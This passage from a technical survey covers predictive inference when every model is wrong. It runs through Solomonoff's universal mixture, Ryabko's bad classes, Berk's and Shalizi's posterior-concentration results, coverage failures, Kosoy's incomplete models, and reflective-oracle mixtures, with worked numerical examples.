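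The conclusion that no realistic predictor can do much better depends on an assumption beyond the mathematics, that whoever designs the rival is a computable process with no relevant information outside q. Someone with relevant private data can beat M_q, and so could the owner of a device that printed the digits of Chaitin's Ω. Excluding such devices requires the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, applied here to the designers of predictors instead of the source of the data. The guarantee is also only comparative, so a learner whose background is irrelevant to its task may predict badly, along with every rival it could have built. It covers only log loss, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that it fails for the number of wrong guesses.

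### A class that no mixture of its members can match

M is compared with a countable list of predictors, but many statistical models have continuous parameters and so uncountably many members. A Bayesian can still average over them with a continuous prior. This works for coins, where Laplace's rule has low regret on every sequence. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) constructs a class for which it fails. A predictor outside the class has average regret that tends to zero against every member on any data, but no Bayesian mixture of the members achieves this.

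The construction starts from a coin that produces 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. A sequence of 0s and 1s is typical if, from some time on, the share of 1s in its first t symbols stays within (log t)/√t of 1/3. The coin produces a typical sequence with probability 1. The class has one member for each typical sequence. As long as the data match its sequence, the member assigns the coin's probabilities to the next symbol. After the first mismatch, it always predicts a third symbol, 2, with certainty.

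Let the data be some typical sequence x. The member built on x loses on average

(1/3) log 3 + (2/3) log(3/2) ≈ 0.92 bits per symbol.

The ordinary coin is not in the class, but it gives the same forecasts on x and so has the same loss. To handle other data, Ryabko averages the coin with a uniform predictor over the three symbols and a mixture of sequences that are eventually all 2s. On any typical sequence, the total loss of this average exceeds the coin's by at most log 3, or about 1.6 bits.

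Now take a mixture of members with any prior W. Members that disagreed with x before the last symbol already predict only 2s, so they contribute nothing. The others agree with the coin. If β is the coin's measure, the mixture's probability for the first n symbols of x is therefore

β(x₁…xₙ) · W(x₁…xₙ₋₁),

where the second factor is the prior weight of the members whose sequences begin with x₁…xₙ₋₁. The first factor costs 0.92 bits per symbol. As for the second, W is itself a probability measure on sequences. If x comes from tossing the coin, no measure has a lower expected log loss than the coin's own, so W costs at least another 0.92 bits per symbol on average. The total is at least 1.84 bits per symbol, averaged over typical sequences, and some sequences must cost at least the average. A predictor that ignored the data and gave all three symbols equal probability would lose only 1.58.

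The best prior spreads its weight over the sequences exactly as the coin does, and its forecasts show where the extra loss comes from. After each 0 in the data, the members whose sequences have a 1 at that position start to predict 2. They hold a third of the weight, so the mixture gives 2 a probability of 1/3. After each 1, it gives 2 a probability of 2/3. The symbol 2 never occurs, but at every step a new group of members starts to predict it. The learner's loss therefore comes from uncertainty about which member to follow as well as from the uncertainty in each member's forecast.

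The result does not depend on forecasts of exactly zero probability. Ryabko notes that mixing every member with a uniform predictor changes the size of the gap but does not remove it. He also argues that the example defeats methods that choose one hypothesis by description length and methods that weight experts by their past losses, because both attach a penalty to each member.

Countable classes avoid this problem because a mixture's extra loss relative to any member is at most log(1/w), where w is the member's prior weight, and this bound stays fixed as the sequence grows. Ryabko's class is uncountable, so its members cannot all have positive weight, and the combined weight of those that still match the data keeps shrinking. M also avoids the problem on Ryabko's sequences, since the ordinary coin is one of its hypotheses. On every typical sequence, M loses at most a constant more than the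 coin.

This protection takes time to work, and even a finite class can have the same problem on a short sequence. There are roughly 2^918 typical beginnings of 1,000 symbols. A class with one such member for each, all equally weighted, would lose about 918 bits to the prior on top of the 918 that the best member loses. The regret would be negligible only on sequences much longer than 1,000 symbols.

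### Why it helps to have the truth in the class

If the data come from a member of the class, a mixture of members can predict as well as any other predictor in the long run. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, proves that for any set of measures and any predictor ρ, some mixture of countably many members has a long-run average loss no higher than ρ's, whichever member generates the data. Ryabko's later book shows that over n symbols, the mixture's expected loss exceeds ρ's by at most 8 log n bits plus terms of order log log n. For a million symbols, the leading term is about 159 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol.

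The proof gives more prior weight to members with a smaller advantage over ρ. Suppose the true process μ has a log loss m bits lower than ρ's on some set of strings of length n. For each m, the proof selects members one at a time, always choosing the one whose strings of this kind add the most ρ-probability to those already covered. After l selections, no member can have uncovered strings with a total ρ-probability above 1/l. The true process gives its strings about 2^m times as much probability as ρ does, so it gives the uncovered ones at most about 2^m/l. About n·2^m selections therefore cover all but 1/n of its probability. Each selected member needs a prior weight of only about 1/(n·2^m), so the mixture's log loss exceeds that member's by at most about m + log n bits. The member's m-bit advantage over ρ offsets all but the log n term. Repeating this for every n and m adds further logarithmic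 terms.

The class built from the 1/3 coin has no such advantage. The data come from outside the class, and the member built on x gives x the same probability as the ordinary coin does, so nothing offsets the loss due to the prior. The outcome changes if we replace each member with one that predicts its own typical sequence with certainty. The class then contains the true process, and the right member has no loss. A suitable mixture loses only the amount due to the prior, about 0.92 bits per symbol, which is the same as the coin's loss.

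The extra loss of 8 log n may not be the smallest possible, but no constant can replace it in general. Ryabko proves this with the class of deterministic sequences that contain only finitely many 1s, and with a fair coin as ρ. The coin loses exactly n bits on the first n symbols of each sequence. For large n, any mixture over the class puts nearly all its weight on sequences whose last 1 comes before place n. Some sequence with a 1 at place n therefore gets a probability much smaller than 2^(−n), so the mixture's extra loss on it exceeds any fixed bound. This lower bound may grow extremely slowly, which leaves a wide gap between it and 8 log n.

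In the middle case, the true process may be outside the class, but some member predicts it well in the long run. Ryabko proves that a mixture of members then succeeds whenever any predictor does. The result holds only in the limit and gives no bound for finite n.

### Whether to enlarge the class

Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to include the true process, even if the average excess loss then cannot tend to zero. Otherwise, he warns, "any combination of predictors in the model class may be useless".

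The theorem shows that bad classes exist, but not how common they are. Finite and countable classes are never bad in the long run, and neither is the uncountable class of all coins. The failure depends on an unusual feature of the members, which imitate a good general predictor on one sequence and behave absurdly on all others. Few people would write down such a model. The broader problem of having more members than the data can distinguish is much more common.

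Enlarging the class can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a coin's bias changes without warning about once every hundred tosses. A class that includes every process of this kind contains the truth, but the learner has to discover a new bias after every change. Ryabko's figure for learning a bias is ½ log n + 1 bits, so the learner loses about 4.3 bits per hundred tosses in the worst case, even if it is told when the changes occur. The class of all processes is certain to contain the truth, but no predictor has a better guarantee for that class than one that gives every symbol equal probability. The advice is therefore useful only to someone who knows enough about the source to exclude most processes.

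The 1/3-coin example suggests a less demanding remedy, adding a good predictor even if it isn't the truth. If the ordinary coin gets half of the prior weight and the original members keep the other half, the mixture loses at most one bit more than the coin in total, so its loss on typical sequences falls from 1.84 to 0.92 bits per symbol. Like the original members, the coin is not the true process, because the source is a single fixed sequence. But someone has to find the missing predictor, and there is no general method for that. Ryabko leaves open which classes need such an addition.

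## The third answer: find where inference settles when every model is wrong

Regret bounds compare total losses, so they hold no matter which hypotheses end up with the posterior weight. Statisticians often care about the weights themselves, because they want to report an estimate, a range of plausible values or a preferred model. The third answer is to treat every model as false and study where the posterior weight goes as data accumulate.

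A posterior weight normally means the probability that a hypothesis is true, which makes little sense if none of them is. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) adopts another reading, due to Bissiri and colleagues. The posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimizes

(total log loss of the hypotheses on the data, averaged over q) + (KL divergence of the prior from q).

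The first term rewards fit and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. Neither requires a true hypothesis, but the user has to agree that this is the right trade-off.

### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on a set he called the *asymptotic carrier*. This set consists of the hypotheses allowed by the prior that have the least KL divergence from the true process.

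For a finite class and independent observations, the proof needs only the law of large numbers. Let P be the true distribution of each observation, and let j and k be two hypotheses. After n observations,

log odds of j against k = log(w(j)/w(k)) + Σ log(j(xᵢ)/k(xᵢ)).

D(P, j) denotes the divergence of j from P. Since log(j/k) equals log(P/k) − log(P/j), each term of the sum has expected value D(P, k) − D(P, j). By the law of large numbers, their average tends to this value with probability 1. If j is nearer to P than k is, the log odds grow in proportion to n and the weight of k shrinks exponentially. A hypothesis that is nearer to P than every other hypothesis ends up with all the weight. For the coins with biases 0.4 and 0.7, the difference is 0.096 bits per toss, which gives the odds of 794 to 1 after 100 tosses with 50 heads.

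*The Bayesian Way* (2025) lists the conditions for a finite class: every divergence is finite, one hypothesis is strictly nearest, and every hypothesis has positive prior weight. Infinite classes need further conditions because the averages may converge at very different speeds, so some hypothesis may still be fitting the data by luck, however much data there is.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give two further conditions for independent data, assuming that a nearest hypothesis exists. The prior must put enough weight on hypotheses almost as close to the true process as the nearest one, and the class must not be too rich. They measure richness by how many groups it takes to cover the other hypotheses, where each group must be one that a statistical test can separate from the nearest hypothesis. The two conditions determine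 how fast the posterior closes in on the nearest hypothesis. For one class of normal mixtures, the distance to it shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of (log n)/√n, where n is the number of observations.

The nearest hypothesis can be false but still give the correct value for the quantity of interest. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, under their conditions, a regression model with normal errors recovers the correct regression function even when the real errors are not normal.

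### Two nearest members

Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never settles within the carrier. This happens, for instance, when the true coin is fair and the class contains only the biases 1/4 and 3/4, equally weighted. Each head multiplies the odds for the 3/4 coin by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the log odds move up or down by 1.585 bits at each toss, with equal probability. After n tosses, their average per toss tends to zero as n grows, but their standard deviation is 1.585√n bits.

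| Tosses | Standard deviation of the log odds (bits) | Chance that the odds favour one coin by at least 729 to 1 | Average number of changes of side so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 62% | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 158 | 96% | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,585 | 99.6% | 398 |

The changes of side never stop, but they become rarer. In about half of all runs, no change occurs between toss 10,000 and toss 20,000. Hutter's alternating sequence kept the odds between these two coins close to even, which random tosses almost never do for long.

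The minimization formula explains the misplaced certainty. Moving all the weight from an even prior to one coin adds one bit of divergence, while the coin that is ahead after 100 tosses typically leads by more than ten bits. The leading coin does fit the past tosses better, but that has no bearing on the next toss. Equal weights would make the forecast exactly right, but with nearly all the weight on one coin, it loses 0.21 bits per toss more than the true probabilities would.

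Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, argues that two models equally distant from the truth should each end up with a probability of 1/2, or at least that the chance of either having a probability above 0.9 should vanish. He shows that neither happens for a fair coin when one model covers all biases above 1/2 + c and the other all biases below 1/2 − c. If c is positive, each model's posterior probability tends to either 0 or 1, with equal chances. If c is zero, each model's posterior probability behaves in the long run like a random number between 0 and 1. The posterior for the bias still converges to 1/2 in that case, so a statistician who looked at it would see that neither model describes the coin well.

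Kleijn and van der Vaart call their example of an exact tie somewhat artificial, but a near tie has the same effect for a long time. With biases of 0.25 and 0.74, it takes about 7,000 tosses for the nearer coin's expected lead to equal one standard deviation of the log odds.

Two recent proposals change the method. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) treats each model's log loss on each observation as a measurement, and estimates the average losses along with their uncertainty. As the number of observations grows, the probability of selecting one of the models nearest the true process tends to 1. If the fair coin gives 55 heads in 100 tosses, the ordinary odds for the 3/4 coin over the 1/4 coin are 59,049 to 1, but a normal approximation to the difference in average loss gives a probability of only about 84 per cent that the 3/4 coin is better.

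In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), the learner moves its weights only part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior. If the 3/4 coin has 90 per cent of the weight, a full update would raise this to 96 per cent after a head and lower it to 75 per cent after a tail. The average is 86 per cent, so repeated small steps move the weights back towards the middle. In the long run, the weights maximize the expected log score of the mixture. This gives equal weights for the 1/4 and 3/4 coins, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 for the 0.4 and 0.7 coins. Both mixtures forecast the correct probability, 1/2, although every coin in them is wrong. According to the paper, Epstein and colleagues had already shown in 2010 that a learner who underreacts still finds the truth when it is in the class. However, the log(1/w) regret bound no longer applies, because it depends on full Bayesian updating.

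Ties are harmless when the tied hypotheses differ only about things that never happen. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) gives an example with four outcomes, where only the first two occur, each half the time. Models that give 0.4 to each of these and divide the remaining 0.2 differently are equally close to the true process. The data do not change the odds between these models, and they all give the same probabilities to the outcomes that occur.

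Tied hypotheses can also differ in how many near-equivalents surround them. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) refines Berk's theorem by showing that the posterior favours those with the smallest *local learning coefficient*, which measures how quickly the prior weight around a hypothesis shrinks as the permitted extra divergence shrinks. A difference of 1/2 in the coefficient shifts the odds by a factor of about √n, or 10 bits after a million observations. This is enough to decide between parameter settings with identical forecasts, but far too little to settle a contest like that between the two coins, where chance moves the log odds by 1,585 bits. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) describes the limiting behaviour as an open problem when there are three or more nearest hypotheses and no single hypothesis has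 positive prior weight.

### Intervals with the wrong coverage

Even with a single nearest hypothesis, the posterior can misrepresent how precisely the data locate it. White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that when the model is misspecified, the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability still converges, but not necessarily to the correct value of the quantity of interest, and the standard tests become invalid.

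Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended the analysis to the whole posterior. Their theorem covers smooth models with finitely many parameters and a unique nearest value, provided the posterior concentrates around that value at the rate 1/√n. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. The posterior's width depends on how sharply the divergence rises around the nearest value, while the estimate's actual variation also depends on how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between observations. The width therefore matches the estimate's variation when the model is correct but can differ from it when the model is wrong.

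In their example, the model assumes normal data with variance 1 and an unknown mean, while the real data have standard deviation σ. The posterior centres on the right mean. Its 95 per cent interval extends 1.96/√n to either side, but the estimate varies with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The interval contains the true mean in 49 per cent of samples if σ is 3, 16 per cent if σ is 10, and 99.99 per cent if σ is 1/2. More data do not help, because the interval and the spread of the estimate shrink at the same rate.

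White proposed test statistics that remain valid when the model is misspecified, and tests for misspecification itself. In the normal example, one can compare the assumed variance with the variance of the data. *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes correcting the intervals by combining approximate posteriors fitted to resampled versions of the data.

### Dependent data

Universal induction deals with sequences in which each symbol may depend on everything before it, so results for independent data are not enough. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, replaces the divergence per observation with the *divergence rate*

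h(ν) = limit of D_n(μ, ν)/n as n grows,

where μ is the true process. The limit must exist for every hypothesis, and the log-likelihood ratio per symbol must settle at the corresponding value on the actual data. This assumption takes the place of the law of large numbers. Under it, the weight of a hypothesis whose rate exceeds the lowest rate by d shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−dn), with d in natural units.

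Shalizi also needs conditions on the prior to conclude that all the weight moves to the hypotheses with the lowest rates. His example is a hypothesis that the data seen so far will repeat forever, which gives those data probability 1 but will soon fail. If such hypotheses had enough prior weight, a new one would always dominate the posterior. He therefore requires a growing sequence of sets of hypotheses whose log-likelihoods converge reliably. The prior weight outside these sets must shrink exponentially, at more than twice the lowest divergence rate. Whether a prior meets this requirement depends on the true process.

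His main example uses the *even process*, which repeatedly tosses a fair coin and prints 0 for heads and 11 for tails, so completed runs of 1s always have even length. The hypotheses are the Markov chains of every finite order whose transitions all have positive probability. None of them is correct, because a chain predicts from only the last few symbols, and after a long run of 1s it cannot determine from them whether the run's length so far is odd or even. The lowest possible excess loss is 0.208 bits per symbol for chains that use the last symbol and 0.104 for those that use the last three, and it halves again with every two further symbols. Longer chains can therefore bring the excess loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no chain in the class reaches zero.

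The posterior keeps moving to chains of higher order, and each chain eventually loses its weight. The mixture's average excess loss still tends to zero, but the posterior can be wrong about the process. It gives the string 010 a positive probability because every chain does, although the even process never produces that string.

*Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) reports a similar result for regression. The true function only has to be continuous, while each regression tree predicts a constant within each region. Some trees come arbitrarily close to the true function, and the posterior concentrates around it even though no tree equals it.

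Shalizi also states that the squared Hellinger distance between each forecast and the true probabilities eventually stays at or below the lowest divergence rate. This bound holds only if the distance is averaged over time. Suppose a source tosses a fair coin except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it always prints 1. If the class contains only the fair coin, the lowest rate is zero, because one extra bit at each of these rare steps is negligible when averaged over all steps. But at each of these steps, the forecast gives 1 a probability of 1/2, while the true probability is 1.

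### Whether a universal class meets the conditions

Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorems assume independent observations. Shalizi's allow dependence, but his worked example is a class of Markov chains. The conclusions below about Solomonoff's class follow from the definitions and the regret bound, with the published theorems as a guide.

One part of Berk's result carries over easily. If two programs' average log-likelihoods per observation converge to different values, the odds against the worse program grow exponentially, so its posterior weight tends to zero. The argument compares only two hypotheses at a time and works for any positive prior weights.

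The total weight of an infinite set of bad hypotheses is harder to control. A program that repeats the data so far must contain them, and the bits this takes roughly cancel its advantage in fit. But long programs are so numerous that their total weight falls slowly with length. For each of the 2^k strings of k bits, the class contains a measure that gives probability 1 to that string followed only by zeros. Each of these measures has a weight of about 2^(−k), reduced further by the bits needed to state k. Together, the measures for a given k weigh at least a constant divided by k(log k)², so the weight of all those with k above m falls no faster than a constant divided by log m. Shalizi's condition requires an exponential fall, so allowing only programs up to a length proportional to the amount of data does not satisfy it, though some other choice of sets might.

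**Whether a nearest program exists.** M belongs to the class it mixes over, and its loss exceeds that of any other member by at most a constant, so no member has a lower divergence rate than M, provided the rates exist. M's posterior weight within the mixture is 2^(−K(M))M(x)/M(x) = 2^(−K(M)), whatever the data x. Because M keeps this weight, the posterior never puts all its weight on a single computable hypothesis, even a true one.

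M is not computable, however, and there may be no computable measure nearest to the source. For example, take a list of all computable measures, which exists even though no program can produce it. Assign every second step to the first measure, every second remaining step to the second, and so on. At each step, the source prints a symbol to which the assigned measure gave probability at most 0.6. The k-th measure then loses at least 0.737 bits on a fraction 1/2^k of the steps. A program that contains the first k measures can predict the source on all the steps assigned to them. If it gives both symbols probability 1/2 on the rest, it loses one bit on a fraction 1/2^k of the steps. Programs that contain more measures lose less, so every computable measure eventually loses its weight to longer programs, as the Markov chains did in Shalizi's example.

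For the coin with an uncomputable bias, each fixed approximation also loses its weight eventually, but Laplace's rule reaches the lowest rate, zero.

Two nearest programs can tie if their forecasts for the symbols that occur become the same, as when they differ only in their first hundred forecasts. Two nearest computable measures can't tie while continuing to disagree as the 1/4 and 3/4 coins do, because the class also contains the predictor that averages their forecasts at each step. Its loss is never more than the average of theirs, and is lower whenever they give the actual symbol different probabilities. If they kept disagreeing by a fixed amount on a fixed share of the steps, the averaged predictor would have a lower loss rate than either. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove the corresponding result for independent data: a class that contains all averages of its members has at most one nearest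 distribution, apart from differences on outcomes that never occur.

This may take a long time to help. On a machine where the fair coin takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the 1/4 and 3/4 coins, it gains 0.21 bits on them per toss and needs roughly 5,000 tosses to catch up. Until then the posterior can swing between the two biased coins.

**The data may have no divergence rate.** A source can alternate between two kinds of block, with each block ending at ten times the step where the previous one ended. In one kind it prints only zeros, and in the other it always prints the symbol that M considers less likely. A program that knows the schedule can predict the zeros and guess on the other steps. At the ends of the blocks, its average loss alternates between about 0.09 and 0.91 bits per symbol. Because this average has no limit, neither Berk's argument nor Shalizi's theorems apply. The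 regret bound still applies because it holds at each step.

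## The fourth answer: hypotheses that describe only part of the process

No computable measure completely describes the source that alternates between runs of zeros and symbols chosen to defeat M, but a learner should still be able to predict the zeros. The fourth answer therefore allows hypotheses that describe only the predictable part of a process. Many measures fit such a hypothesis because it leaves the rest of the process unspecified.

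Online classification has this structure. A learner sees an image of a character, predicts its label, sees the correct label and goes on to the next image. A short rule may connect images with labels even if nobody can describe the process that selects the images. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) reduces this to a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits may follow any pattern or none. The paper proves that M can fail to learn the repetition.

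### How M can miss a repetition

M loses probability to programs that print the data so far and then nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence on which this loss interferes with the forecasts forever.

The first step is to find strings that M gives almost no chance of continuing. For a chosen number n, the search starts with the empty string and runs the program that approximates M from below. Whenever the program shows that M gives more than 2^(−n) to the current string followed by some bit, the search appends the other bit. Each appended bit abandons more than 2^(−n) of M's probability, so the search appends fewer than 2^n bits. If z is the final string, M gives at most 2^(−n) to each of z0 and z1.

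The string z itself is far more probable, because a program that contains n can print it by following the same procedure. That program never halts, because it cannot determine that z is complete and keeps checking whether to append another bit. Describing n takes at most about 2 log n bits, so M(z) is at least a constant divided by n². For n = 50, the two continuations together have a probability of at most 2^(−49), while z has a probability of at least that constant divided by 2,500.

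Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together for larger and larger n, then write every bit twice. They make n grow fast enough to outweigh the description of the earlier strings. A program that prints a string and stalls is easy to convert into one that prints the doubled string and stalls just before the last repetition. M therefore keeps losing probability at the even positions, and at infinitely many of them its probability for the correct bit is below some fixed number less than 1.

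The wrong bit's probability still tends to zero, while the correct bit's stays above a positive constant. Someone who always guesses the symbol to which M assigns the higher probability will therefore get every even bit right from some point on, although M's probabilities for those bits do not converge to 1.

### Why rescaling the forecasts helps

Lattimore and colleagues prove that normalised M, which is M rescaled so that its probabilities for the next bit add up to 1, learns the repetition and every other rule of the same kind. Such a rule is a program that reads the data so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions and they are all correct, normalised M's probability for the predicted bit tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

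The proof bounds the probability of programs that print the data so far followed by the wrong bit. Because the rule is computable, each of these programs can be modified to halt right after the first bit that breaks the rule, so that it prints only the string ending in the wrong bit. M's probability for that string is therefore at most a constant times the probability that a random program prints exactly that string and halts. Changing the last bit hardly affects the length of a string's shortest description, so a random program is about as likely to print exactly the correct string and halt. But M's probability for the correct string also includes programs that print it and continue. In an unpublished result of 2010, Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved that the halting programs' share of M's probability tends to zero along every infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's share does too.

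The rule only has to return an answer on the beginnings of the actual sequence. Suppose the sequence consists of programs that each print something, each followed by the first bit of its output. A rule that runs the program and reports the bit would run forever on a program that printed nothing, but no such program occurs in the sequence. Normalised M therefore learns to predict the output bits. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules that may run forever instead of abstaining. They give no rate of convergence.

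### Why low regret does not exclude the failure

M's regret bound holds on every sequence, including the doubled one. One competitor is the computable measure that gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and each repetition a probability of 1. This measure loses n bits on the first 2n symbols, and M's total loss is at most a constant higher. But M loses at least a fixed amount at infinitely many even positions, so its loss on the even bits grows without limit. M can stay within the bound only by losing less than one bit per symbol on the odd bits. It can do this because the construction derives those bits from M's own approximations. A bound on total loss therefore allows a learner to offset errors on the predictable bits with gains on the others.

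A stronger competitor with the same gains is a hybrid that copies M's forecasts for the odd bits and predicts every repetition with certainty. Its loss equals M's loss on the odd bits. If M dominated the hybrid, M's total loss on the even bits could never exceed a fixed number of bits, and the failure could not occur. Since the failure does occur, the hybrid is not in M's class. This is because the hybrid copies M's forecasts, and each forecast is a ratio, M(xa)/M(x). A program can raise its lower bounds on both terms towards the true values, but raising the denominator lowers the ratio, so the program never has a lower bound on the forecast.

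### Models that leave something open

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, defines a partial hypothesis, or *incomplete model*, as a convex set of measures, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. A set with one member is an ordinary hypothesis, and the set of all measures places no constraint on the process. The repetition rule is the set of all measures under which each even-numbered bit equals the bit before it with probability 1. Another of Kosoy's examples uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2 and contains every measure that gives each symbol a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This fits any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random symbol 30 per cent of the time.

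Kosoy proves that, for any countable family of incomplete models that meets a condition on their forecasts, a single forecaster converges to every correct model. For each model that contains the true process, the distance between the forecaster's predictions and those the model allows tends to zero with probability 1. The true process need not be simple or computable, and no model in the family needs to describe it fully.

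The condition requires that, after each history, there is a convex set of permitted forecasts containing the forecast of every measure in the model. These sets must have a closed graph, so that limits of permitted forecasts remain permitted. When the alphabet is finite, a smallest choice of such sets always exists.

The distance between two forecasts of the whole future is the largest difference between the expected values they give to any function of the sequence whose largest absolute value and steepness add up to at most 1. Steepness depends on how the distance between sequences is measured. If that measure stayed fixed, the theorem would be trivial, because all sequences that share a long history would be close together, and so would any two forecasts about them. Kosoy therefore rescales it as data arrive. For the repetition rule, two sequences are at a distance of 1 if they differ at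 the next symbol, 1/2 if they first differ one symbol later, 1/4 if two symbols later, and so on.

With this scale, the forecaster's probability of a match tends to 1 for the next pair of bits and also for the pair a thousand places ahead. The theorem does not cover the event that all future pairs match. It is weaker in this respect than Blackwell and Dubins's result for ordinary mixtures, which covers every event about the infinite future.

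The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. For each incomplete model, some gamblers make bets that profit on average under every measure in the model whenever the forecast lies outside what the model allows. If the forecast gives a match a probability of only 0.6, for example, a gambler can pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on a match. Convexity guarantees that a suitable bet exists, because a plane can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. By a fixed-point theorem, there are prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit. This limits what each of them can win, so the forecast cannot keep falling outside what a correct model allows. Kosoy adapts the method from logical induction, a theory of probabilities for mathematical statements. Incomplete models also underlie infra-Bayesian decision theory, which uses them to choose actions.

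Kosoy's forecaster is not a version of M. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy leaves aside the forecaster's computational cost.

### Reflective oracles

To make a universal mixture learn partial rules, we can try to include the hybrids in its class, but this requires programs that can compute the mixture's own forecasts. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself, but an ordinary oracle does not solve the problem. For example, a halting oracle, which reports whether any given program eventually stops, would let programs compute M's forecasts. But programs with that oracle can express more hypotheses than M covers, and they cannot compute the forecasts of the best mixture over this larger class.

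*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Given a program, which may toss coins, and a threshold p, the oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p and no if the probability is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would never output 1, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the threshold at which the rules permit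 a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all such programs at once.

A program may also run forever without producing the next bit. Suppose that after a certain history a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. Kusum (discussed below) uses a version of the oracle that fixes a number between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers every question about this case as though that number were the probability of a 1. The rest of the probability is assigned to outputting a 0. Every program therefore defines a measure, and a program with the oracle can compute that measure's forecasts to any precision by trying different thresholds.

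We can now list all these measures and take their average, weighted by program length. A program with the oracle can approximate this average from below, and the oracle turns that program into a measure R that is at least as large as the average on every string. R therefore dominates the whole class and belongs to it. Cole Wyeth and colleagues gave this construction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

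A program with the oracle can compute R's forecasts, but it cannot defeat R by trying to print the less likely symbol each time. To choose a symbol, the program queries the oracle about whether R's forecast for a 1 is above 1/2. Because the program's own measure is in the class, R's forecasts have to approach the program's actual probabilities. This can happen only if R eventually forecasts exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers the query at random. The program then produces something close to fair coin tosses, whose probabilities R predicts correctly.

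### Forecasts within computable bounds

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a fellowship report written with Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar as mentors, uses R to learn incomplete models. Each model consists of a program that gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability that the next bit is 1, both of which may depend on the history. Bounds of 0 and 1 leave a step open. The following models all have this form:

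| What the model states | Where it applies | Lower bound for a 1 | Upper bound for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each even bit repeats the bit before it | Even steps | 1 after a 1, 0 after a 0 | 1 after a 1, 0 after a 0 |
| Each even bit repeats the bit before it with probability 0.9 | Even steps | 0.9 after a 1, 0.1 after a 0 | 0.9 after a 1, 0.1 after a 0 |
| A sensor replaces one bit in five, at random, with a fair coin toss | All steps | 0.1 | 0.9 |

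Let d_t be the distance of R's forecast from the permitted interval at step t, which is zero if the forecast lies inside. If the true process respects the bounds, then

E[ d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + … ] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) · (ln 2)/2,

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the bounds and C depends only on R and the coding conventions. The sum is finite with probability 1, so R's forecasts approach the permitted intervals. If K(l, u) + C is 300 bits, the expected total is at most 104, and R's forecast is more than 0.1 outside the interval on at most about 10,400 steps in expectation.

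The proof compares R with a clipped predictor, which makes the same forecasts as R except that it moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearer end. With an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, for instance, a forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.6. A program with the oracle can compute R's forecasts and clip them, so the clipped predictor is in R's class. Its description consists of the program for the bounds plus a fixed number of bits. By dominance, R's total loss exceeds that of the clipped predictor by at most K(l, u) + C bits on every sequence.

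Clipping also reduces the expected loss whenever it changes the forecast. Let μ, ρ and ν be the true probability of a 1, R's forecast and the clipped forecast. Since μ lies in the interval and ν is the point of the interval nearest to ρ,

D(μ, ρ) − D(μ, ν) ≥ D(ν, ρ) ≥ 2(ν − ρ)²,

where D is the divergence in natural units. The second inequality is Pinsker's. If the true probability is 0.5, changing the forecast from 0.75 to 0.6 lowers the expected loss by 0.123. The middle term is 0.054 and the squared term 0.045. Summing over all steps, the expected total of 2d_t² cannot exceed the (K(l, u) + C) ln 2 that dominance allows, and dividing by 2 gives the theorem.

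This argument does not describe the bits that the model leaves open. On those steps the clipped predictor copies R, so any gains or losses are the same for both. M lacks this protection because its own hybrids are outside its class.

Kusum also extends the theorem to events about the next m bits, such as "at least one of the next five bits is a 1". The bound is then m times as large, with about log m added to the description length. The factor m arises because the proof cuts the sequence into blocks of m bits and repeats the argument for each of the m possible starting points.

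### Rules for selected bits

When a model fixes the next bit exactly, the theorem applies to each individual sequence that obeys the model's rule. The measure that gives such a sequence probability 1 satisfies the model's bounds, and anything that holds with probability 1 under that measure holds on that sequence. R therefore learns the repetition on every sequence that contains it, however the odd bits are generated.

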